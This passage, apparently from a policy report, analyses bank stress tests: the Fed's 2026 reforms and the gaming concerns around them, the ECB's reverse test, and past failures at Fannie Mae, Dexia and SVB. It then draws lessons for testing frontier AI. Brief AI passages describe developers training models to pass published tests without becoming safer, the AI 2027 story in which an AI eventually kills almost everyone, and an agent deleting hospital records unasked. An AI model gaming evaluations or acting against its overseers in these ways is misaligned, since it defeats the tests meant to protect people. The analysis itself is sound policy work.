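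People also disagreed about how severe the scenario was. The Federal Reserve considered it about as severe as the previous year's. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* lists a somewhat smaller fall in house prices than in 2025, but larger falls in share prices and commercial property prices. Barr had placed the severity of the proposed version at the low end compared with earlier tests, while one commenter called it too severe and implausible. The theory offers a distance for settling such arguments, but that distance depends on which factors and years of data the analyst uses.

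### Extra shocks for trading banks

Loan losses build up over many quarters, but a trading bank can lose money in days. The Federal Reserve therefore adds a global market shock for banks with large trading operations. It applies this shock to their trading positions and some other assets they hold at market value. Eight of the 32 banks in the 2026 test faced it, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs.

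Each of those eight banks also had to absorb the default of its largest counterparty, the trading partner whose failure would cost it most. BNY Mellon and State Street faced the counterparty default but not the market shock. They hold securities for investors, which can expose them to a large client's failure even if they trade little for themselves.

These additions cover the failure of one counterparty at each bank, but not the chain of losses that could follow if several large banks were in trouble at the same time. Barr cites this gap as a reason for cautious assumptions elsewhere in the test. Supervisors can partly compensate for damage the models leave out by overstating the rest. But as with the cyber-attacks in the theory section, a bank cannot learn what else to prepare for from a scenario that only makes the recession larger.

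### From losses to capital requirements

The Federal Reserve (2026) reported in June that the 32 banks would lose $708 billion in the 2026 scenario. About $200 billion of that would come from credit cards, $160 billion from loans to businesses and $75 billion from commercial property. The banks' combined capital ratio would fall by only 1.6 percentage points, and every bank would stay above the minimum.

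The fall was so small partly because banks keep earning money in the scenario. Compared with 2025, loan losses were higher and gains on bonds were smaller, but higher interest income more than made up for both. Someone looking only at the capital ratio could mistake this improvement in projected income for safer lending.

In a normal year, the results determine each bank's stress capital buffer, the capital it must hold on top of the minimum. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the rule:

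buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest ratio in the scenario + four quarters of planned dividends

The dividends count as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and the buffer cannot be lower than 2.5%. Suppose a bank's ratio falls from 13% to 10.5% and the bank plans dividends worth 0.6%. Its buffer is 3.1%, which it adds to the minimum ratio of 4.5%. If its ratio had fallen by only 1.6 points, the formula would give 2.2% and the 2.5% floor would apply. For a bank at the floor, a slightly milder or harsher scenario may not change the requirement.

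The 2025 results took effect in this way on 1 October that year. The 2026 results did not, because the Federal Reserve kept the existing requirements in place until 2027, when it plans to run the test with models that take account of public comments. Governor Lisa Cook thought the extension was necessary to protect the programme's credibility. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* because the requirements would no longer reflect the banks' latest risks.

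The timing of the test created another difficulty. The Federal Reserve proposed the scenario on 24 October 2025 and tested the banks' balance sheets as they stood on 31 December, so a bank could have used the two months or so in between to rearrange its assets and do better under the scenario.

### Should banks see the test in advance?

A stress test that sets a bank's capital requirement works like a regulation, and banks argue that they should be able to examine and challenge it. Their trade associations sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024 over the secrecy of its models and scenarios. That month, the Federal Reserve's *Due to evolving legal landscape* (2024) announced plans to open the test to public comment. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve published the models, the proposed guides and the 2026 scenario.

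Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that regulators should not shield capital requirements from public scrutiny (RegReport, *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency*, 2025). The Federal Reserve also expects that if banks know how much capital a new line of business will require, they can plan further ahead and may lend more.

Publishing the model also lets outsiders find mistakes through checks they could not make while it was secret. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) describes a commenter who tried and failed to reproduce the paths for output, income, inflation and other variables from the published documentation.

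Barr's main worry is that banks will optimize for the test. He gives an example from the late 2010s, when some banks bought contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But they did little to make the banks safer, because they were short-term and would have become far too expensive to renew as a real recession approached.

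The two-factor bank from the theory section can show how bad this might get. It loses 3x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is the rise in unemployment and x₂ the fall in house prices. Suppose it learns that the test will raise unemployment by 3 and leave house prices alone. It sells some of its exposure to unemployment and buys a great deal of exposure to house prices, so that it now loses x₁ + 5x₂:

| | Loss in the published test | Worst loss at distance 3 |
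|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $9 million | $10.8 million |
| After the change | $3 million | $16.7 million |

The loss in the test falls by two thirds, while the worst loss in an equally plausible scenario rises by more than half. A real bank would find it harder to lower its test loss this way, because the Federal Reserve's scenarios change many more variables. But the bank would have the models as well as the scenario, and could look for assets whose risks the models underestimate.

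The recession contracts are good evidence that banks game stress tests, but weaker evidence that secrecy prevents it. Banks bought the contracts before the Federal Reserve disclosed its full models. They only needed to know that the scenario would be a deep recession, which had been clear from the framework since 2013. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice by means other than secrecy.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, adds several objections. Banks will complain about assumptions that raise their requirements and keep quiet about those that are too lenient, so each round of comments may weaken the test a little. A long public process will make the models slow to change. Banks may also neglect their own risk models and rely on the Federal Reserve's. Many may then crowd into the same assets, those that the Federal Reserve's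 models treat favorably, so a flaw in one model would weaken the whole system.

The Federal Reserve received five comments on the 2026 scenarios, and no commenter asked for a fundamentally different kind of scenario. It largely kept the proposed severity of the recession. Apart from updating the data, the main changes it lists made the market shock milder for some mortgage securities and commodities. Barr predicted changes in this direction, but one round with five comments is too little to establish a trend.

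The effect on capital is also disputed. Barr calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. His figure leaves out a fourth model, for banks' income, which the Federal Reserve expected to offset most of the difference. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model relies on the banking industry's own estimates and so gives banks a reason to make those estimates optimistic. He also objected that the Federal Reserve acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

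Barr would prefer to separate the test from capital requirements. The Federal Reserve would set buffers by ordinary regulation and use the test to look for weaknesses. It would then have no legal reason to publish the models in advance, and could run several scenarios each year and change them quickly. While he was vice chair for supervision, the Federal Reserve tried this approach by running extra scenarios that did not affect requirements, including one with high inflation in a stagnant economy and another in which large firms outside the banking system failed.

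Parlatore and Philippon's model gives his proposal some support, because well-chosen scenarios helped most when the supervisor could target particular risks. But a test with no automatic consequences depends on supervisors being willing to act on what they find, and it gives banks fewer ways to challenge supervisors.

Anyone who used tests to decide whether companies could release AI models would face the same choice between publishing the tests and keeping them secret. A developer that knew the tests could train a model to pass them without making it safer in other situations. If the tests were secret, the developer could fairly question whether they measured the right thing.

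### The final rules

The Federal Reserve's board approved the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), with Barr voting against. Every year, the board will ask for comments on the scenarios and on important changes to the models.

According to the Brazilian news report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, from TNOnline, the rules also require two market shocks each year instead of one. For each bank, the Federal Reserve will count whichever shock causes the larger loss. Two opposite shocks would catch both of the invented trading firms in the theory section, but banks can still study the shocks in advance.

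From 2028, the Federal Reserve will average each bank's last two stress test results when it sets the buffer. It expects the reforms together to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without changing their total much. However, averaging also makes the buffer slower to reflect changes in risk. If a bank takes on more risk and its fall in capital in the test grows from three percentage points to five, its next requirement will reflect a fall of only four.

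Banks welcomed the rules. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thought the test had become too hollow to set capital requirements and should instead be a flexible tool for finding weaknesses (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report). On 3 December the banking groups told a court they were dropping their lawsuit over the stress tests (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

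### Europe's reverse test

In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, ran a reverse stress test of 110 of them, described in *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*. Each bank had to find a geopolitical scenario that would reduce its capital ratio by at least 300 basis points, or three percentage points.

The ECB based the target on past crises. Over the previous 15 to 20 years, when a national banking sector in the European Union lost capital in a given year, the median fall was about 225 to 250 basis points. The ECB wanted a slightly larger fall than that. About a fifth of the banks chose a larger fall than the ECB required.

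The formula for reverse testing finds the most plausible scenario, but the ECB asked for the one most relevant and material to each bank, even if another was more likely. The answers therefore do not show how probable a loss of 300 basis points is, or whether a bank has missed a more likely scenario that would cause it.

Banks had to consider three transmission channels:

- Through financial markets, uncertainty makes investors sell risky assets.
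- Through the real economy, a conflict disrupts trade and supplies of raw materials, and borrowers struggle to repay.
- Through safety and security, physical attacks or cyber-attacks cause damage directly.

They could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would offer new support. In 2009, by contrast, public support had made the American test credible. The difference makes sense because the American authorities needed to calm investors during a crisis, while the ECB wanted banks to prepare for one without counting on a rescue.

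The banks' scenarios included wars, sanctions, energy shortages, political instability and cyber-attacks. About a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Others involved an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a trade dispute between China and the United States, or tension over Taiwan. In some scenarios, interest rates rose and borrowers defaulted, while in others rates fell and the banks earned less from lending, a range that a single scenario from the ECB could not have covered.

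The drawback of this variety is that the ECB could not rank the banks by how well they survived, since every bank lost roughly the amount it had been told to lose. The ECB instead compared how large a shock each bank needed to reach that loss, and found large differences. If one bank reaches the target with a recession of three standard deviations and another needs six, the ECB cannot tell from the size of the shock alone whether the second bank is twice as safe or its model underestimates its losses by half.

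### From a story to a loss

Most banks estimated the losses from their scenarios sensibly, but some did so crudely. In some cases the ECB found no clear link between a bank's scenario and the loans most exposed to it. Some banks' results reacted far too strongly or too weakly to changes in output or unemployment, and in some cases loan losses unexpectedly fell. Other banks assumed they could keep expanding in a severe crisis.

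Many banks also failed to account for how losses could reduce their access to cash. When a bank loses much of its capital, depositors and lenders may start to withdraw their money, which could cause the bank to fail. Yet several banks projected little strain on their cash and funding after losing 300 basis points of capital. The median liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it might have to pay out over 30 days of stress, fell only from 186% to 163%, still above the legal minimum of 100%.

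Operational failures were even harder to translate into a capital loss. Eighty-six banks listed cyber-attacks among the disruptions they might suffer, and 57 ranked them first. But the ECB did not count such operational risks towards the 300 basis points, so a bank could rank cyber-attacks first without working out what they would cost. Some banks included them indirectly, by assuming attacks on power or transport networks that left their borrowers unable to repay.

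Only ten banks listed fraud by their own staff. That is unsurprising in a test about geopolitics, but it also shows a limit of asking institutions to write their own scenarios. A bank can describe a weakness of its own that a common scenario would miss, but only if somebody there knows about it, which excludes positions that a trader has hidden well. An AI developer could likewise write a scenario around a known flaw in its model, but not around one that its evaluations did not reveal.

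### When every bank has the same plan

The ECB also asked banks what they would do to limit the damage. On paper, the banks that estimated the effects of their plans could recover a large part of the lost capital. But many had similar plans:

| Management action | Share of banks planning it | How far it depends on outside conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend dividends or cut payouts | 59% | partly |
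| Reduce or stop new business | 50% | partly |
| Sell loans or other assets | 40% | directly |
| Raise new capital | 22% | directly |
| Cut costs | 44% | very little |
| Strengthen computer systems and recovery from cyber-attacks | 74% | very little |

In an example with invented prices, a bank that sells €10 billion of loans at 95% of their value loses €500 million. If dozens of banks try to sell similar loans in the same month, the price might fall to 80%, and the loss would be €2 billion. The sale would then use up capital that the bank had meant to save. New shares are also hard to sell when investors are frightened and other banks are issuing shares.

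Some actions protect one bank by hurting others. If half of all banks stop taking on new business, companies that rely on credit may fail, and their existing lenders will lose money. Each bank's plan may look reasonable to its own board, which sees only that plan. The ECB could see the conflict because it had collected all 110 plans.

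## Past crises as a check on stress scenarios

Passing a stress test implies that an institution could withstand a shock of a certain kind and size, and a real crisis sometimes tests that claim. If an institution collapses after a reassuring stress test, the designers may have left out the factor that did the damage, or included it but moved it too little. The loss function may have underestimated the loss from the shock. The scope of the test may also have excluded the institution, the assets or the type of failure that mattered.

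### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of American home loans in mid-2008. From 2002 their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), used a stress test to set a capital requirement for both companies. Prominent economists judged that the risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if the companies met this requirement. On their reported figures, both met it easily in every quarter until September 2008, when the government declared them insolvent and took control. The rescue cost the Treasury $187.5 billion.

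Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of OFHEO's stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. The test's ten-year scenario copied the path of house prices in one southern region of the United States from 1984 to 1993. Prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters, then fell by 11% from peak to trough. In the real crisis, national prices fell by 18%, with no such delay. The delay made the scenario milder because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan.

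The loss function was also badly out of date, because OFHEO had estimated it from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. To separate the effect of this fault from that of the mild scenario, Frame and colleagues ran the old model on the actual path of house prices and interest rates. For the end of 2007, it still predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years, but about 2% did. In the older data, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely.

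Frame and colleagues then worked out when the test would first have shown losses above 0.45% of the loans, the minimum capital that the law required for guarantees:

| Model of defaults | With OFHEO's house prices | With the actual fall in house prices |
|---|---|---|
| As published in 2001 | third quarter of 2008 | fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | fourth quarter of 2007 | around the start of 2007 |
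| Re-estimated, with extra factors such as credit scores and local unemployment | second quarter of 2007 | third quarter of 2006 |

Simply updating the model would have given as much warning as knowing in advance how far house prices would fall.

Even the best version showed no problem before 2006. It implied that the companies could have survived the same housing crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. The test's scope was too narrow because it covered only loans already on the books, and more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 not to include future loans, because any assumption about them would be speculative. AI developers face a similar gap when they test a model and then retrain it or give it new tools.

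OFHEO had reasons not to change the model. The law required that anyone with the data could reproduce the test, so OFHEO published every equation and would have had to consult the public again before changing one. It also depended on Congress for its yearly budget, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had powerful supporters there. The case supports Barr's warning that public consultation makes models slow to change, though the Federal Reserve does not depend on Congress for its budget and has much more power over the banks it tests.

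### Why tests before 2008 raised no alarm

On 19 August 2008, the International Monetary Fund reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient. The country's three largest banks collapsed in early October. In *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012) write that they know of no test of a whole banking system that identified the growing weaknesses before the global financial crisis.

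They put much of the blame on the models. Most assumed that losses grow in proportion to the shock and took little account of how troubled banks make the economy worse. But in a fragile system, a shock of ordinary size can set off forced sales and a collapse in lending. A proportional model can produce crisis-sized losses only from an enormous shock, which managers will probably dismiss. Before the crisis, for example, banks lent to each other for three months at 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points above a benchmark for overnight rates. The gap later passed three percentage points. A designer proposing that figure in 2006 would have struggled to defend it as plausible.

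Borio and colleagues show how a stress test can underestimate losses even when it assumes a severe shock. Banks held securities backed by pools of loans. These securities had little history of their own, so analysts commonly treated them like company bonds with the same credit rating. Borio and colleagues repeat this procedure from February 2007, applying the highest default rates ever recorded for company bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression, and a price fall three times as large as the one in the worst year since 1990. For every rating except the highest, the result was still milder than what happened.

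The Swiss bank UBS had partly hedged the holdings that later caused most of its losses. Past data suggested that the hedges would cover any fall in the holdings' value, so the bank's models counted the exposure as zero. Borio and colleagues point out that the stress test would have shown no weakness even if UBS had used the actual crisis as its scenario.

These examples might be unusual, but Alfaro and Drehmann, in *Macro stress tests and crises*, found similar problems in a sample of 43 banking crises in 30 countries between 1974 and 2008. For each crisis, they built a simple model of economic growth using only earlier data. They then applied the worst shock in that country's record, starting a year before the crisis, and compared the simulated fall in growth with the real one:

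| Crises | Number | Share in which the simulated stress was too mild |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% |
| Began in 2007 or 2008 | 11 | 100% |
| Followed three years of growth above 2% | 29 | 83% |
| Followed three years of growth below 2% | 14 | 36% |

The comparison is of economic growth, not bank losses, and the banking crises themselves deepened many of the slumps. Still, the difference between the last two rows is large. Borio and colleagues attribute it to booms making vulnerable banks look strong. The Federal Reserve's rule for raising unemployment further in good times partly offsets this, but it cannot correct a loss function estimated from data from the same good times. In Alfaro and Drehmann's sample, the statistical relationships broke down around 28 of the 43 crises.

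### Dexia

In 2011, several European governments were struggling to borrow, and banks held large amounts of their debt. The European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) gives the results of a test on 90 banks. In the scenario, output fell four percentage points below the baseline and banks took losses on some government bonds. To pass, a bank had to keep its capital ratio above 5%.

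Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that specialised in lending to local authorities, easily passed the 2011 EU stress test. According to Dexia's *Résultat du stress test 2011 à l'échelon de l'Union européenne* (2011), its capital ratio would fall from 12.1% to 10.4% under stress, leaving €7.9 billion more capital than it needed to pass. Only eight banks finished with a higher ratio (FIRSTonline, *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test*). Less than 12 weeks after the results came out, Dexia was close to collapse, and Belgium agreed to pay €4 billion for its Belgian arm. This was the second of three rescues, and in 2014 the French, Belgian and Luxembourg governments still had an €85 billion guarantee on Dexia's borrowing (HEC Finance Club, 2014).

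Critics pointed out that the scenario did not include a government default. The European Banking Authority had kept the scenario in line with the European Union's commitment that no member state would default. Dexia therefore recorded a loss of €4 million on the government bonds in its trading book, although it set aside €765 million against government debt it held elsewhere. The authority's chair, Andrea Enria, later conceded that the test had failed to reassure markets, especially because of how it treated government debt (City AM's *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*).

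But the scope of the test was at least as much to blame. Dexia financed long-term assets with short-term borrowing, and in the autumn of 2011 it could no longer renew enough of it. In the scenario, its borrowing costs rose from about 2.1% to 4.7%, but its lenders never refused to lend. The test measured whether Dexia had enough capital, when the immediate danger was that it would run out of cash. Adding a government default to the scenario would have increased the losses on bonds, but the test still wouldn't have checked for a cash shortage. The European Banking Authority knew about this danger and warned in its report that a worsening debt crisis could make funding more expensive and harder to get.

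The European Commission defended the test by saying that government debt markets had worsened since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). This is a weak defence, because supervisors run stress tests to learn what would happen if conditions got worse.

### The 2020 pandemic

The Federal Reserve published its 2020 scenario in early February, weeks before the pandemic shut down much of the American economy:

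| | Severely adverse scenario | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | rises to 10% by the third quarter of 2021 | reached almost 15% in April and fell below 7% by December |
| Share prices | fall by 50% | fell by about a third in five weeks, then recovered |
| House prices | fall by 28% | rose |

The designers had not considered a pandemic, and unemployment peaked far higher than they had assumed. Yet the large banks' loan losses were much smaller than a model based on earlier recessions would have predicted. Congress sent money to households and businesses, so Americans' total disposable income rose that year even though millions had lost their jobs. The usual link between unemployment and default did not hold, this time in the banks' favour.

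We therefore cannot tell whether the banks would have survived the same shock without public support. The scenario was more severe than the real events in some ways, since its slump lasted much longer and it included a fall in house prices that did not happen.

In *Scenario design for macrofinancial stress testing*, De Meo compares a model-based approach with the use of a historical scenario to see whether a better method could have produced a more suitable scenario on the eve of the pandemic. The model simulates many joint paths for the economies and financial markets of several countries. An imagined investor then selects from these a scenario that is severe but still plausible. De Meo measures plausibility first with the Mahalanobis distance, described in the theory section, and then with entropy pooling, which lets the analyst add an opinion.

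Suppose a model produces 100 equally likely futures and output collapses in two of them. The analyst thinks a collapse has a 10% chance, not 2%. Entropy pooling changes the probabilities as little as possible to fit this view, so each of the two collapse futures rises from 1% to 5% and each of the other 98 falls to about 0.92%. Futures that had seemed too unlikely can then count as plausible.

De Meo concludes that the approach can select a suitable scenario ahead of a rare event, and that opinions help include unprecedented events. The evidence is limited to one pandemic, which De Meo knew about when designing the comparison. An analyst in January 2020 would have needed to already hold the right opinion. Entropy pooling also only reweights futures the model has already simulated.

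### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology companies and their investors and put much of the money into long-term bonds backed by the US government. These bonds carried little risk of default but lost value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from near zero to more than 4.5% in the year to March 2023. On 8 March the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and had asked for about $100 billion more by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank.

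The bank had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. It crossed the threshold of $100 billion in assets in 2021, but transition rules delayed its first test until 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, which Barr led and published in April 2023. The review also criticises the looser rules for banks of this size that the Federal Reserve adopted in 2019. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to meet the full liquidity requirement, and the review estimates that it would have been about 9% short in December 2022.

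An earlier stress test would probably not have helped. In the Federal Reserve's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023, short-term interest rates stayed near zero or fell towards it, so the bank's bonds would have held or gained value. Even a scenario with rising rates might have had little effect on the bank's capital ratio, because accounting rules let it exclude most of the fall in its bonds' value from its regulatory capital. As with Dexia, a capital test also does not show whether customers will withdraw their money.

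According to the review, the bank failed its internal liquidity stress tests in 2022, so it had some warning. Its managers also changed the assumptions behind their risk measures in ways that made the risks look smaller, instead of reducing the risks, and better scenarios would not have solved that problem.

### How severe is severe?

The European Central Bank's economists have tried to measure severity against past episodes more consistently. Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios*, compare the scenarios used in European stress tests since the authority's early exercises. In one of their methods, the average of past mild episodes scores 0 and the worst episode scores 100:

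score = 100 × (scenario value − average of mild episodes) / (worst episode − average of mild episodes)

Figueres and colleagues score the severity of a scenario against past recessions. If unemployment peaked at 9% on average in mild recessions and at 13% in the worst one, a scenario with a peak of 12% scores 75, because 12 is three quarters of the way from 9 to 13. They calculate such scores for output, unemployment, share prices and other variables, and average them. They also score how far the scenario departs from its baseline, because a rise to 12% is a bigger shock from 6% than from 10%.

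A high score does not mean that a scenario is severe enough. A designer can score 100 by copying the worst episode on record, but the next crisis may be worse. The test of loan-backed securities with default rates from the Great Depression would have scored very high on such a scale, yet the losses it projected were too small.

A second method measures how much a statistical model's usual shocks would have to change to produce the adverse scenario instead of the baseline. The result ranges from 0.5, for no change, towards 1, for a scenario extremely unlikely under the baseline. It was 0.81 for the 2020 scenario, about 0.93 for 2023 and about 0.90 for 2025. An earlier study described a scenario with a value of 0.83 as unlikely but not completely implausible. Unlike an average of separate scores, this method accounts for how the variables move together.

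The 2023 scenario was somewhat more severe than the 2025 scenario by both methods. The 2025 scenario becomes the more severe one when Figueres and colleagues account for starting conditions. Debt was growing more slowly in 2025 and asset prices had fallen, so it took larger shocks to produce a deep recession in their model. This adjustment treats rapid borrowing as a danger sign, as Borio and colleagues recommend. Which scenario was harsher therefore depends on what each is compared with.

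None of these methods measures how much a particular bank would lose. For example, in a recession with a very high score and falling interest rates, Silicon Valley Bank could have made money on its bonds.

### What the record cannot show

Banking crises are rare, and they often happen together. Alfaro and Drehmann's 43 cases are a large sample for this subject, but the 11 from 2007 and 2008 were largely one global crisis. The best-known cases are also a biased sample. Researchers study Dexia because it failed soon after passing the 2011 test, but few people write about the banks that passed and stayed open. To calculate how often the test was wrong, we would need to know how many of the 82 banks that passed later needed help, and how many of the eight that failed the test would have collapsed if nobody had acted.

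Public rescues make both numbers hard to find. At the end of 2010, the 90 banks in the European test held about €160 billion of capital from governments. Without it, 18 of them would have been below the 5% pass mark before the stress began. Rescues make the recorded losses smaller than the shock would otherwise have caused, so a scenario that was too mild can look adequate. Alfaro and Drehmann's comparison has the same problem. Their simple models leave out the rescues that helped the real economies, so the stress scenarios may have fallen even further short than the table suggests.

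A stress test can also make its own warning look mistaken by prompting banks to act on it. Twenty banks would have failed the European test on their 2010 accounts alone, with a total shortfall of €26.8 billion. But the European Banking Authority gave banks until the end of April 2011 to strengthen themselves, and they added about €50 billion of capital, some of it from governments. Only eight then failed the test, with a shortfall of €2.5 billion. If the other 12 survived because of the new capital, the test worked, but they would also have survived if they had never been in danger.

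### Finding weakness and building resilience

Despite these limits, the case that stress tests are poor at finding hidden weakness is fairly strong. Tests missed the problems at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, at UBS and at Dexia for different reasons, and Alfaro and Drehmann's results suggest that scenarios drawn from history are usually too mild after a boom. Such scenarios do better when the economy is already weak. Borio and colleagues likewise think tests can be very useful once a crisis has begun, because the sources of trouble are visible by then and bankers are more willing to accept a harsh scenario. Their main example is the US test of 2009.

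Building resilience is less demanding, because the designer does not have to identify the right threat. Capital that a bank raises to survive an imagined recession can absorb losses from a pandemic or a fraud just as well. The €50 billion that European banks raised in 2011 made them safer whether or not the scenario was good. OFHEO's test produced a capital requirement below the fixed minimum that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac already had to meet, so it reassured investors without making the companies hold more capital.

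A general reserve protects against some kinds of harm better than others. It can cover losses on bad loans, but it did not stop Dexia and Silicon Valley Bank from losing their funding, even though each had a capital ratio well above the minimum. A developer of advanced AI could hold money to compensate victims of an accident, but the money could not undo a large loss of life. The developer would have to rely more on finding weaknesses in advance, or on safeguards that work even when nobody foresaw the cause of the trouble.

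## Expert judgement: which risk factors matter for catastrophic AI risk

A bank supervisor can build its baseline from private forecasts of unemployment, which everybody defines in much the same way. Forecasters of advanced AI disagree by decades about when it will arrive, and they often define it differently.

### Forecasts that differ by decades

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert expected AGI in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a median of 2047.

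Both dates depend on a demanding definition of AGI, which requires it to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. They also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave a median probability of 80%. An expert who held both median views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

In July 2026, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The expected date therefore differed by about four years depending on the definition used.

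The AI Futures Project, a small research group, expects faster progress than the institute's panel does. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. The measure comes from METR, a research organisation that gives AI systems software tasks and defines each task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it.

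Projected task length is very sensitive to the doubling time. According to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), METR's estimate of the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four, and the latest models succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert 16 hours. With a seven-month doubling time, that length would reach about 170 hours after two years, or a month of full-time work. With a four-month doubling time, it would reach about 1,000 hours, or six months of work. Neither projection gives a date for AGI, because METR's tasks cover only software.

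Forecasters' past results on AI are also discouraging. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research organisation, notes that Metaculus users barely beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress. On another set of AI questions, their yes-or-no forecasts had an average squared error of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for somebody who always answers 50%. In a later tournament, superforecasters and specialists debated the risk of human extinction from AI for months, and neither group moved much towards the other's view. These results are several years old, but in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

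Even if we knew when AGI would arrive, we would know little about how much harm it would do. The same system could do far more damage if criminals obtained it in its first week than if hospitals and software companies had a year to prepare. A central forecast can serve as a baseline, but someone still has to decide which conditions to make worse in the stress scenario.

### One storyline or several scenarios

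*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells one detailed story about the near future. A fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own AI research, China steals one of its models, and systems far more capable than people appear around the end of 2027. In one ending, the company races on and its AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down, switches to models that people can supervise more easily, and keeps control. Some of the authors already thought at publication that these events would probably happen later than in the story.

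The detail lets a sceptic say exactly which step seems wrong, such as the theft or the speed of the automated research. But a long story is unlikely to come true as written, even if every step is likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Readers can easily overlook this because the details that lower the probability also make the story more vivid.

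The two endings share a history until the company's decision, so comparing them resembles a sensitivity test. The comparison suggests what slowing down could achieve in that world, but it doesn't show whether the same decision would matter if nobody had stolen the model or if progress had been half as fast.

Convergence Analysis recommends testing each policy against several scenarios instead. The economist Anton Korinek, for example, considered three: AGI in about five years, AGI in about 20 years, and business as usual. The AI developer Anthropic described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard it will be to make AI safe. Ideally, a policy would work in all of them. Most policies work in only some, so forecasters still have to estimate how likely the scenarios are, but this is a narrower question than when AGI will arrive.

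### What a bank-style test would need

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a series of studies for Microsoft, Kathryn Judge breaks a bank stress test into a scenario, the bank's data, the regulator's model and a remedy for banks with too little capital. Each of these would be harder to supply in a stress test of an AI developer.

Capital can absorb a bank's losses whatever their cause, but an AI developer has several protections that can't be measured in a common unit. Suppose skilled testers need 40 hours to get past a model's refusals. A stress scenario could reduce that to 20 hours to test whether the developer would still detect the attack in time. But those refusals would not stop an agent from deleting a hospital's records when nobody had asked it to. A test would therefore need a separate pass mark for each kind of harm, and a strong result on one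 could not make up for a weak result on another.

The data are also different. A bank's records show who owes it money and on what terms. A developer can hand over its logs, its training records and the model itself, but none of these directly shows what the model would do in an untested situation. Evaluators have to run the model to find out, and their results depend on the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well frontier models, the most capable ones available, can carry out cyber-attacks. The Bank of England notes that these tests may understate the models' peak abilities. The tests also included no active defenders, so they do not show that the models could reliably attack a well-defended target.

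A supervisor needs legal powers and independence from the companies it tests. Before 2008, private credit-rating agencies did much of the work of assessing mortgage securities. The issuers paid them, and the agencies sometimes helped design the securities they later rated. Regulations required many investors to rely on those ratings, which turned out to be far too generous. A private evaluator that depends on AI developers for fees and access to models could face the same pressure to be lenient.

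Public supervision of AI is newer and patchier than that of banks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had powers to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. The history of bank stress tests gives some reason to think that other countries would not simply compete to have the weakest rules. After the American test of 2009 calmed investors, other major jurisdictions adopted their own tests, and no such competition followed. But they did so after a crisis had shown them the harm weak supervision can do, and it would be terrible if countries learned about catastrophic AI risk the same way.

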